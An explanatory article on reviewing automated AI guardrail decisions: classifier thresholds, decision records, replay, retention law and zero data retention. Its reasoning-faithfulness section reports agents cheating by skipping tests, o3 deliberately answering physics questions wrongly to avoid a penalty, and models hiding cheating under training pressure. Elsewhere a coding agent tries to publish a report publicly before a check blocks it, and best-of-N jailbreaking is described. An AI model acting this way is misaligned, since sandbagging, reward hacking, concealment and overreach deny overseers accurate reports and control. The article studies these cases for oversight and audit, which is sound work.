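# Appeal and forensic review of automated AI guardrail decisions

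## What an automated guardrail decides, and the three kinds of review

An automated guardrail is a check that runs outside an AI model and can allow, block, reroute or restrict a message, an account or an action. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents usually run several at once. They also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and users may not be able to tell a refusal by the model from a block by a guardrail. A model refuses by writing a reply like any other, while a guardrail can stop the request before the model writes anything or cut the reply off partway.

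Most guardrails are classifiers, models that give content or behaviour a score or a label such as "likely cyber abuse". Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own Claude models. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), each classifier detects a particular type of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation.

### One message, several checks

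Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a chatbot. The service computes a hash of the photograph, a short code that identifies it, and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse images. A hash can only match an image that somebody has already catalogued, so OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also uses a classifier to detect new material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) names Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, as the source of that classifier and of part of the hash library. When the classifier flags an image, the company takes it down temporarily and a human moderator decides whether it is illegal, according to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers 2024.

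Input classifiers examine more than the question a user types. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists memory, files, web search results and content from connected services among the material the company's checks cover. A user can therefore trigger a guardrail with text that someone else wrote and that the user has never read.

The main model then writes its answer, and the checks continue. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers of checks. A fast classifier determines only whether the conversation touches one of these subjects. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the reply using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors numerical patterns inside the main model as it writes. When a pattern suggests that harmful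 content is coming, the system holds back the text while a separate check determines whether the reply is harmful.

Some misuse shows up only across many messages. A user can split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI therefore sets risk thresholds for whole accounts, and an account that reaches one may get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives automated influence operations as an example of what this can find.

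AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, need a further check. Each request to use a tool, such as one to delete a file, is a tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a setting called auto mode uses a classifier to check the riskier calls before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit inside the project folder unchecked, while shell commands and web requests go to the classifier. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the tool calls but removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive justification could sway the result.

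This classifier replaces a person clicking "approve", a job people do poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor swapped one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 testers refused it, while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases.

OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving agents runs while the agent works, rather than approving each action beforehand. It can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it does. This matters to an investigator because a paused agent may already have done damage, whereas a denied tool call never ran.

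### What the checks can do

The effects range from a brief notice to a report to the police.

- A guardrail can block a message or a reply. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* applies this to prompts, to the model's answers and to uploads.
- It can warn. An automated system at OpenAI tracks each account's history of violations and sends messages about possible termination.
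- It can reroute a request to another model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Claude Opus 5 as risky cybersecurity work, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.
- It can limit a feature. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists restrictions on sharing content and on access to custom chatbots. Anthropic can disable its computer-use tool for an account that shows signs of misuse.
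- It can lead to the suspension or closure of an account. Repeated violations are one ground among several: Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also names account creation from an unsupported location.
- It can start a report to an authority. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) places human reviewers between the automated flag and that step.
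- It can deny an agent's action. In Claude Code the agent receives the denial and looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

Other measures are hard for users to notice, and users cannot contest a measure they do not know about. For example, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply to a suspected spammer, and OpenAI can move an account into a stricter blocking configuration.

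### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A guardrail acts when a classifier's score reaches a set threshold. Imagine 1,000 messages about computer security, of which 10 ask for working malware and the rest are harmless. The classifier scores each message from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.8, the guardrail blocks 7 of the malware requests and 5 harmless questions. Those 5 are false positives, permitted messages that the guardrail restricts. The 3 malware requests that got through are false negatives. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.5, the guardrail might catch 9 of the malware requests, 2 more than before, but also block 40 harmless questions, 35 more than before.

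Anthropic favored caution in this tradeoff when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model that can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, with almost all biology queries blocked. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, measured the effect on ordinary users. Between 9 and 12 June 2026 they entered 500 common health questions, and the system rerouted 243 of them (48.6%) to a weaker model. It rerouted 88.9% of the questions about cancer and none of those about treatments. Rerouting depended more on vocabulary than on danger, and questions containing the word "survive" were rerouted 95% of the time. The researchers used the first 500 questions of their set in alphabetical order, which is not a random sample, so the overall rate may not hold for health questions in general.

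A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without an equal rise in the other. By early August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology reroutings fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic kept a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier still catches. The company intends these reroutes but still counts them as false positives. A reviewer therefore has to decide first whether to judge such a reroute by the rule against dangerous help or by the wider boundary that Anthropic drew around that rule.

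The design of the check also affects how often it makes each kind of error. Claude Code's auto mode has a quick first stage, which Anthropic tuned to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage that reconsiders only what the first has flagged. In Anthropic's evaluation of an early version, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions that the check missed from 6.6% to 17%, though Anthropic had only 52 real examples to measure this on.

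### Appeal, reconstruction and audit

During one session inside Anthropic, a coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the check on tool calls denied the action. An engineer who knew that the report was harmless might file an appeal to ask whether the denial was right. A security team would want an incident reconstruction to learn why the agent turned to a public site and whether anything had leaked earlier in the session. Whoever is responsible for the check as a whole would need an audit to find out how many of its denials are mistaken and how many leaks it misses.

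An appeal concerns one decision and comes from the person or organisation it restricted. The reviewer needs the content the guardrail judged, the rule it applied and the effect of the decision. Without the content, the reviewer can confirm that the system acted but cannot judge whether it should have.

The practice took shape in social media. In May 2018 a coalition of human rights organisations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts. The coalition demanded that platforms publish enforcement figures, notify the people affected and offer a way to appeal. The second version, which followed a consultation in 2020 and 2021, is more specific about appeals. Under this version, the reviewer should have had no part in the original decision and should know the language and cultural context of the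 content. The user should be able to submit further information and should receive the reasoning behind the result. Twelve large companies, including Apple, Facebook and Google, endorsed the Principles, but the coalition acknowledges in its own history that very few have fully met them.

The Principles are voluntary, but Articles 17 and 20 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act legally require the services it covers to give notice and handle internal complaints. The Act may cover an AI chatbot only in part. Anthropic treats only some aspects of its Claude.ai service as falling within it.

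A reconstruction also concerns a single case, but the case may contain hundreds of decisions. The company, a customer whose systems were damaged or a public authority may ask for one. It depends on the activity log, the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, which has to include the calls that the guardrail allowed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of an incident into system factors (choices in design and development), contextual factors (such as the tools available to the agent) and cognitive errors (the agent misunderstands information or decides badly). The cognitive error is closest to the harm but arises from the other two, so examining the last step alone is not enough. If malicious text on a web page hijacks an agent, the page is a contextual factor and weak input filtering is a system factor, but a record of the final tool call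 would contain neither.

This way of working comes from aviation accident investigation and the study of human error in other industries. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, published by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, the investigating state should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and is encouraged to publish a final one within 12 months, with findings, causes and safety recommendations. The sole aim is prevention, and the investigation does not apportion blame or liability. Unlike an appeal, which has to end in a verdict on a decision, a reconstruction can find that every guardrail followed its rules and still identify what went wrong. AI long lacked the reporting duties that provide information for such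 investigations. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) had to infer likely causes from publicly known cases, because outsiders seldom learn the exact causes.

An audit covers many decisions at once. The company's own quality staff, a regulator or an outside auditor may carry it out. They need a sample of decision records with the scores, the threshold and the guardrail version, and an independent judgement of the right answer in each case. The sample has to include what the guardrail let through, because a user whose forbidden request succeeds has no reason to complain, and false negatives therefore hardly ever surface through appeals. Anthropic's 52 examples of overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which is why there were so few.

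The methods come from factory inspection. At Bell Labs in the 1920s, Walter Shewhart invented the control chart, which plots a measurement over time against upper and lower limits to separate ordinary variation from changes that need investigation. Harold Dodge worked out how to accept or reject a batch of goods from a sample, at a known risk of being wrong. An auditor can apply the same methods to a guardrail's decisions. If the weekly rate of false positives leaves its usual range just after the company installs a new classifier, the new version is the first thing to examine. The revised Santa Clara Principles call on companies to publish the accuracy of their automated processes, including changes over time and differences between languages, and encourage them to open those systems to periodic outside audits.

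## What to record when a guardrail decides

A decision record covers one guardrail decision and stores what the guardrail checked, which version checked it, what result it gave and what happened to the user. The company's software has to write most of the record at the moment of the decision, because some facts, such as the threshold then in force, may be impossible to find a week later. Staff add the rest when somebody appeals or reviews the case.

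In an invented case, a school's network administrator is dealing with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that its makers can demand payment to unlock them. At 09:40 she writes to a chatbot, "Our server got hit this morning. I have a copy of the malware on an isolated test machine." The chatbot gives general advice. At 09:42 she writes, "The ransomware encrypts the backups first. How does it find them, and how do I make it skip them?" A classifier scores this message 0.83 for malware development, above the threshold of 0.80, so the guardrail blocks it.

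### The fields of the record

| Field | Value in the example | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | D-48213; 14 May 2026, 09:42:07 UTC | Which decision is the user appealing against, and what came before and after it? |
| Account and product | Account A-1907; web chat, free plan | Whom did the restriction affect, and did this product have rules of its own? |
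| Content judged | The 09:42 message, word for word | Did the message break the rule? |
| Context | Classifier received no earlier messages; link to the full conversation | What information did the classifier lack? |
| Guardrail version | Cyber input filter 3.2 | Which software made the decision, and did others get the same treatment? |
| Policy version | Malware policy 12, section 4 | Which rule applied on that day? |
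| Score, threshold and label | 0.83; 0.80; "malware development" | Was it a close call, and would another threshold have changed it? |
| Stated reason | "User asks how to control which files ransomware encrypts" | What explanation did the classifier give at the time? |
| Earlier flags relied on | None | Did an earlier mistake contribute to this decision? |
| Restriction, scope and duration | Message blocked before it reached the main model; this message only | What did the user lose, and for how long? |
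| Human involvement | None before the block | Has any person looked at the case? |
| Notice shown | Template N-7, in English | What did the user know when she decided whether to appeal? |
| Appeal and result | Filed 15 May; block reversed 18 May | Did the company correct the mistake, and everything that depended on it? |

The record of a blocked tool call needs more fields. How long to keep a record and how to prove that nobody has altered it are separate problems.

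The content and its context need separate fields because a classifier often receives only part of a conversation. Here it received only the 09:42 message, which could easily come from someone building ransomware. Read with the 09:40 message, it is a question about defence. A reviewer who sees only the classifier's input may well confirm the block. One who sees the whole conversation, but not which part the classifier received, will probably reverse the block but may wrongly blame the classifier. Retraining the classifier might do little good in this case, while passing it the earlier message might solve the problem.

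A guardrail sometimes judges the chatbot's reply rather than what the user typed. When it stops a reply partway, the user never sees all the text it judged, and only the company has a full copy.

The model, the policy text and the threshold can change independently, so each record needs the model version, the policy version and the threshold value. Category names can change too. The EU runs a public database of statements of reasons, the notices that Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires when a service restricts content or an account. The European Commission revised the database's categories on 1 July 2025, according to its *API and Schema*. It renamed "Unsafe and/or illegal products" to "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" and removed the category for pornography or sexualised content. Older entries keep their old labels, and the Commission publishes a table that matches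 them to the new ones. A company that edits its policy needs a similar table to compare blocks from before and after the change.

A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance that the message breaks the rule only if the company has checked that about 83% of messages with that score do break it. The record should contain the threshold that applied to the account at the time of the decision, which may differ from the one in the general configuration file because some companies apply stricter settings to some accounts.

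Earlier flags matter because a mistaken one can affect later decisions about the account. Suppose the company suspends any account with three blocked messages in 30 days, and the administrator reaches three in early June. If the suspension record lists the three blocks by identifier, a reviewer who reverses D-48213 can see that the suspension is also in doubt. If the record contains only "repeated violations", probably nobody will notice that one of the three blocks no longer counts.

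The EU's database offers a useful model for recording how long a restriction lasts. It has separate end dates for restrictions on an account, on payments, on the service and on the visibility of content. Platforms leave the date blank when a restriction is indefinite. A company's own record would be clearer with the word "indefinite", since a blank can also mean that somebody forgot to enter the date.

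The database records human involvement more crudely. Platforms state whether they detected the content automatically and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. "Partially" can cover both a moderator who studied a conversation for ten minutes and one who clicked "confirm" on a list of 200 cases. To support an appeal, a record should show who reviewed the case, what material they looked at, and whether they did so before or after the restriction took effect. The EU's AI Act requires something closer to this in one field, remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces on camera footage against a database. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association of electrical engineers, lists the identity of the people who verified the results among the minimum contents of the log.

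### Three readers of one record

The administrator appeals on 15 May. The next day the company replaces version 3.2 of the filter with version 3.3, which gives her message a score of 0.41.

The appeal reviewer starts from the message, the conversation and section 4 of the policy, which forbids help with building malware but permits analysis for defence. The administrator wants to keep the ransomware away from her backups, and the isolated test machine fits her account, so the reviewer reverses the block. The reviewer gives the score little weight, since a permitted message can score 0.99 and a forbidden one 0.81. The 0.41 from version 3.3 is a good reason to look at the case again, but it doesn't settle the appeal, because that version might be too lenient.

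Suppose that in June the same ransomware turns up at two other schools, and the chatbot company wants to know whether its product helped the attacker. An investigator sorts the records by time. The guardrail blocked the 09:42 message before it reached the main model, so the model produced no reply. At 09:45 the administrator rephrased the request, and that message scored 0.78 and went through. The investigator now knows that the request got through three minutes after it was blocked, and which reply to read. If the company had kept no record of the allowed message, the investigator might have concluded that the user never got an answer.

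To an auditor, the administrator's record is one of perhaps 5,000 blocks by version 3.2. The auditor uses its score, threshold, label and version, along with the successful appeal, which is evidence of a false positive. The auditor can run all 5,000 stored messages through version 3.3 and count how many would now pass. Somebody then has to judge a sample of those by hand, because each may be a corrected false positive or a new false negative.

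If the company had stored only the account, the date and the words "policy violation", the reviewer would have had to rely on the administrator's copy of the conversation, if she had kept one, and would not have known which rule she had allegedly broken. The investigator could not have told whether a guardrail had blocked the message or the model had refused it. The auditor could have counted blocks per day but not rerun any of them. By 18 May the company could not easily have repaired the record, because the version that produced the score was no longer in service.

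### Replay and why it can fail

Replay means running a stored input through the same or another version of a guardrail to see what it decides. It takes five steps.

1. Fetch the input exactly as the classifier received it, including any instructions and policy text that the company's software wrapped around the message.
2. Load the version named in the record, with the same settings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that incident reports include the exact model and system version and, where they are not sensitive, the temperature and the random seed. Temperature controls how much chance enters a language model's choice of words, and the seed is the number from which the computer generates its random choices.
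3. Run the input several times and compare the results with the stored score. If they do not fit, something about the setup differs from the original, and the comparison has to wait until somebody has found it.
4. Change one thing: the version, the context, the policy text or the threshold.
5. Save the result as a new entry with its own date and version, and leave the original score alone.

In the example, five runs through version 3.2 give 0.83, 0.79, 0.85, 0.81 and 0.84. The original score fits this range. Five runs through version 3.3 give scores between 0.38 and 0.44, so the difference between the versions is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the reviewer adds the 09:40 message to the input for version 3.2, the score falls to 0.52, and the old classifier would have let the question through.

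None of this works if the old version is gone. A company that rents its classifier's model from another firm may lose access when that firm retires it, and a company with its own model may have discarded the software around it. For severe incidents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that developers give investigators access to the same model version and runtime environment, which they can do only if they have kept both.

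Missing context is harder to spot, because the replay runs normally and produces a misleading score. A classifier may have received a web page that has since changed, or a summary of the user's earlier chats that the service has since overwritten. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in tests of AI agents. An agent's instructions and other inputs come from the test, the software around the model and the model's provider, and it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received.

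When a classifier reads the policy as part of its instructions, a record that doesn't identify the policy version can mislead a reviewer. Suppose the classifier judged a message on 14 May, and the record pointed only to "the current malware policy". The next day, somebody added the sentence "Analysing malware on an isolated machine is permitted" to section 4. A replay on 18 May would apply the new rule to the old message, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the classifier had made a mistake.

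Random variation can also change a guardrail's decision when the same message is replayed. Kirgis and colleagues warn that the graders in agent tests, which are often language models, can turn clear behaviour into a misleading score because their judgements vary between runs. They recommend logging the grader's input, marking rules and decision. A language-model classifier does much the same job as such a grader. If its scores for one message follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.80 will block that message about 84% of the time. A single replay score of 0.79 therefore does not show that the original record was false. Fixing the random seed reduces the variation but may not remove it, because rounding in parallel calculations can differ between runs.

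The company therefore has to store, as they were at the time, the things that a later run may not reproduce:

- the score and label from every stage of the check, including a fast first stage that only passed the message on;
- the classifier's stated reason, which a language model may word differently each time;
- any reply, or part of a reply, that the guardrail withheld;
- the search results, files and memory that the classifier received;
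- the threshold and any risk level attached to the account at that moment;
- the notice that the user saw, and the decisions and notes of any human reviewer.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* goes further and recommends that agent developers store the complete inputs and outputs of every component by default, including filters, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. It also recommends a change log for each new version, covering the training data and the surrounding code. In the example, a change log might have shown the reviewer why version 3.3 scores the message so much lower, which replay alone cannot do.

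### Whether a machine-written reason shows the cause

The classifier in the example is a language model. Its stated reason is a fair description of the administrator's message, but it may not explain why the classifier produced a score of 0.83.

A language model writes its output in order, so if the classifier gives its label before its reason, the written reason cannot have contributed to the label. If the reason comes first, the model uses it as part of the text from which it produces the label, so the reason may well influence the label. Features of the message that the reason doesn't mention can also influence the label. The record should therefore preserve the classifier's whole output in its original order.

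Research on written reasoning gives reasons both to keep it and to distrust it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent set out to cheat on a programming task by skipping the tests of its code, and its written reasoning clearly showed the plan. Kirgis and colleagues quote a similar case, in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty. An evaluator who saw only the answers might have concluded that the model was bad at physics.

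In the same work, Baker and colleagues warn that when developers put strong pressure on a model's written reasoning, for example by penalising it for reasoning about cheating, the model can learn to hide the behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues for the more general point that a model's explicit reasoning does not always match the process behind its answer.

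The 2025 experiments concern models working on tasks. A classifier that writes one sentence about a message is a simpler case, so it would be a mistake to apply the experiments' rates of unfaithful reasoning to it. The effect of training pressure does seem relevant, though. If a company rewards its classifier for giving reasons that appeal reviewers find convincing, the reasons may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

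Replay can test an individual reason. The classifier's reason was that the user wanted to control which files the ransomware encrypts, so the tester deletes the words "and how do I make it skip them" and runs the message again. If the reason is right, the score should drop sharply. Suppose it drops only to 0.81, while replacing "encrypts" with "damages" lowers it to 0.35. The classifier was then reacting mostly to the word "encrypts", as the filter that Adiniaev and colleagues examined did with "survive". The test is imperfect because an edited message may score oddly if it reads unnaturally, and if either of two features would be enough for a block, removing one changes nothing.

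A company should mark the reason for a guardrail's decision as machine-written and store it apart from the rule the guardrail applied and from anything a human reviewer wrote. A reviewer who treats a fluent machine-written sentence as a finding of fact may uphold a block that the message does not justify. The EU's database requires a free-text account of the facts behind each decision but has no field for whether a person or a model wrote it.

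### Recording some of what the guardrail allows

The company needs records of allowed messages to count false negatives in the audit and to test, by replay, whether a new version would block permitted messages that the old one allowed. Keeping every allowed message would meet both needs, but it would mean storing a great many private conversations that nobody has any reason to suspect. Keeping a random sample is a reasonable compromise.

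Suppose a guardrail allows 990,000 messages a day, and 500 of them are violations. A 1% sample contains 9,900 messages and, on average, 5 violations, which gives the right estimate of 500. But by chance the sample might contain 2 or 9 violations, which would give an estimate of 200 or 900.

The company can get a more accurate estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the allowed messages score between 0.50 and 0.80, including 400 of the 500 violations. The company keeps 10% of these messages and 1% of the other 970,000. On average, it finds 40 violations among the higher-scoring messages, each counted as 10, and 1 among the rest, counted as 100, so the estimate is again 500. The company stores 11,700 messages instead of 9,900, and the typical error of the estimate falls from about 220 to about 120.

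This works only if each record also includes the probability with which the company selected the message. Without it, an auditor could not tell whether a violation in the sample represents 10 violations or 100. The sample also has to include low-scoring messages, because a classifier that has never learned to recognise some kind of abuse is likely to give it a low score, so the worst gaps may be far from the threshold.

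Official formats tend to omit cases where the system took no action. An entry in the EU's database must contain a restriction, so content that a platform left alone never appears there. According to VDE's summary, the minimum log for remote biometric identification covers the input data that produced a match, so an auditor with only that log would have no record of the faces that the system should have matched but did not.

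### Existing formats

No widely used format covers the whole decision record. The EU's database comes closest on the legal side. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million entries that eight large social media platforms had submitted in the second half of 2025. Each entry must contain the restriction, the facts behind the decision in up to 5,000 characters, and the law or contract term that the platform applied, with an explanation. The platform must also state the type of content it restricted and whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative.

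The database has no field for a score, a threshold, a guardrail version or the result of an appeal. It also leaves out the content itself, and the European Commission forbids platforms to submit personal data. Trujillo and colleagues point out that an entry alone is not enough to identify the post or the user. Outsiders can therefore count restrictions and compare the stated grounds but cannot judge whether a given restriction was right. Each entry has an identifier that the platform assigns, so a platform that stores the same identifier in its own, fuller record can connect the two when a regulator asks.

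OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the data that programs emit about their own operation, so that one monitoring tool can read the logs of many programs. Its conventions for generative AI have included an event for evaluation results since version 1.38, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. The event can carry a numerical score, a readable label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. A separate attribute holds the chat history that the model received. A guardrail's score, label and stated reason would fit well in the event's fields. The notice and the appeal are part of the company's dealings with the user, so it would probably keep them in another system and link the records by identifier.

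TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, notes that the conventions make recording the content of messages opt-in. This protects privacy, but a company that never switches it on may have a score of 0.83 and no record of the message that was scored. The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* gives their status as "Development", and tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old format by default. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so two services in the same company may log the provider under different field names. An investigator who searches for only one name will miss the records that use the other.

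The third format, ISO/IEC 24970, is a draft international standard on logging in all kinds of AI systems. Voting on the draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to its Slovenian edition, SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached its final draft by 5 June but was not finished. ISO (2026) did not list it among the standards published in July. A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and is meant to help providers comply with Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically.

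The draft covers logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The table of contents in the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists user requests and their results, possible attacks and model drift among the events that should trigger an entry. An annex includes a sample data structure, but the standard prescribes no fixed set of fields, so two companies could both follow it and keep records that are hard to compare.

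Much of the information that VDE lists from the draft concerns errors, including codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery. This information is useful when a guardrail crashes, but the guardrail that blocked the administrator's message was working as designed and produced no error code. A company that logged only errors would have no record of her case.

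## How long to keep the records, and how to show they are unaltered

A reviewer cannot judge a blocked message that the company has deleted. But blocked messages include some of the most private things people type, including harmless questions blocked by mistake, and companies are under pressure from both privacy law and business customers to delete them early. Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its policy of keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

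### What the law requires

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to file an internal complaint, counted from the day the platform informs them of its decision. The article sets no storage period for the content, but it requires platforms to handle complaints diligently, which is hard once the content is deleted. In the ransomware example, the school's network administrator learned of the block on 14 May. If the Act applied to her chatbot, she could complain until at least 14 November. Under a 30-day deletion rule, her message would be deleted in mid-June, and a reviewer who opened the case in November would have only the label and the score of 0.83.

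Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, to help people recognise risky situations and monitor how the systems work. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19), and so must deployers, the organisations that use the systems (Article 26(6)). Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

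Even then, most chatbot guardrails will fall outside the high-risk class, because the class depends on what a system is for. Annex III of the Act lists uses in fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A filter that blocks requests for malware on a general chatbot is not among them. A similar classifier could be high-risk if a university used it to detect cheating in exams, or if an electricity company used it as a safety component to check an agent's commands to the grid. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

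The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how long a company may store personal data but sets no fixed period. Under Article 5, a company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, except where the company needs the data to meet a legal duty or to make or defend a legal claim. A company can therefore make a good case for keeping a blocked message until the deadline for complaints passes, but it would struggle to justify keeping every conversation in case one becomes useful.

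Article 18 of the GDPR also lets a person require the company to keep personal data it would otherwise delete, if the person needs the data for a legal claim. The Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What AI companies keep

Anthropic publishes separate retention periods for consumers, in *How long do you store my data?*, and for businesses, in *How long do you store my organization's data?*. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the company's treatment of deleted ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI sets separate rules for its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models.

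| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Deleted within 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| Claude API | Deleted within 30 days of receipt | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Deleted within 30 days after the user deletes the chat | No fixed period; longer for legal or security reasons | No period given |
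| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs | No fixed period; longer where the law requires it or to prevent harm | Up to 30 days in the same logs, with the same exceptions |

Nearly all these periods are maximums, so they do not guarantee that a blocked message will still exist five months later. Because Anthropic may keep scores longer than messages, it may hold a score for up to five years without the message that produced it. If such a score still counted against an account, nobody could check whether it had been right.

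A mistaken flag can also lengthen storage. If a classifier wrongly marks a harmless message as a violation, Anthropic could keep it for up to two years instead of removing it within 30 days of the user deleting it. The longer storage helps users who appeal but harms the privacy of those who don't. A company could return the message to the ordinary deletion schedule once an appeal succeeds and the auditors have recorded the mistake.

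Records of agent sessions can be kept much longer than records of chats. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' own machines that reach its Compliance API stay there for six years unless the customer's organisation has set another period. By contrast, OpenAI keeps no abuse monitoring logs for its moderation service, a classifier that other companies can use in their own guardrails. A company that relies on this service therefore has to store each score when it arrives.

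### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. The guardrails still run, so the provider can block a request and have nothing to review afterward.

The arrangement has exceptions. Anthropic may keep content that its safety systems have flagged for up to two years, even for these customers. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier has flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person then reviews them. OpenAI may also withdraw the arrangement for particular models, after written notice to the customer, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

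Anthropic went further on 9 June 2026 and made 30-day storage a condition of using its most capable models. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic argues that it needs stored conversations to detect misuse spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. An investigator could not reconstruct the attempt without the stored prompts.

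OpenAI addresses the same problem with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of a suspected risk. OpenAI's staff cannot read the content, even when the system flags it. Customers investigate with their own records and can choose to share some of them when they appeal.

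Anthropic has since moved towards a similar design. Its *Covered Models* announces a scheme that will let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud. The company plans to phase it in from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can get zero data retention for their own internal applications.

These designs protect confidentiality, but they make an appeal depend on the customer. Suppose the administrator had asked her question through a software firm's helpdesk tool, built on a provider's API, and the provider had restricted the firm's account. She would have to persuade the firm to appeal and share her message. The provider would then have to decide whether the message it received was the one its classifier had evaluated. The problem is worse in an incident, because the customer that holds the records may be a suspect.

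### When a court overrides deletion

A published deletion period is only a default. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused their request to preserve all the logs. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a blanket order, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

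By May the judge had no assurance that OpenAI would save any of this data without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored content of theirs to preserve. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

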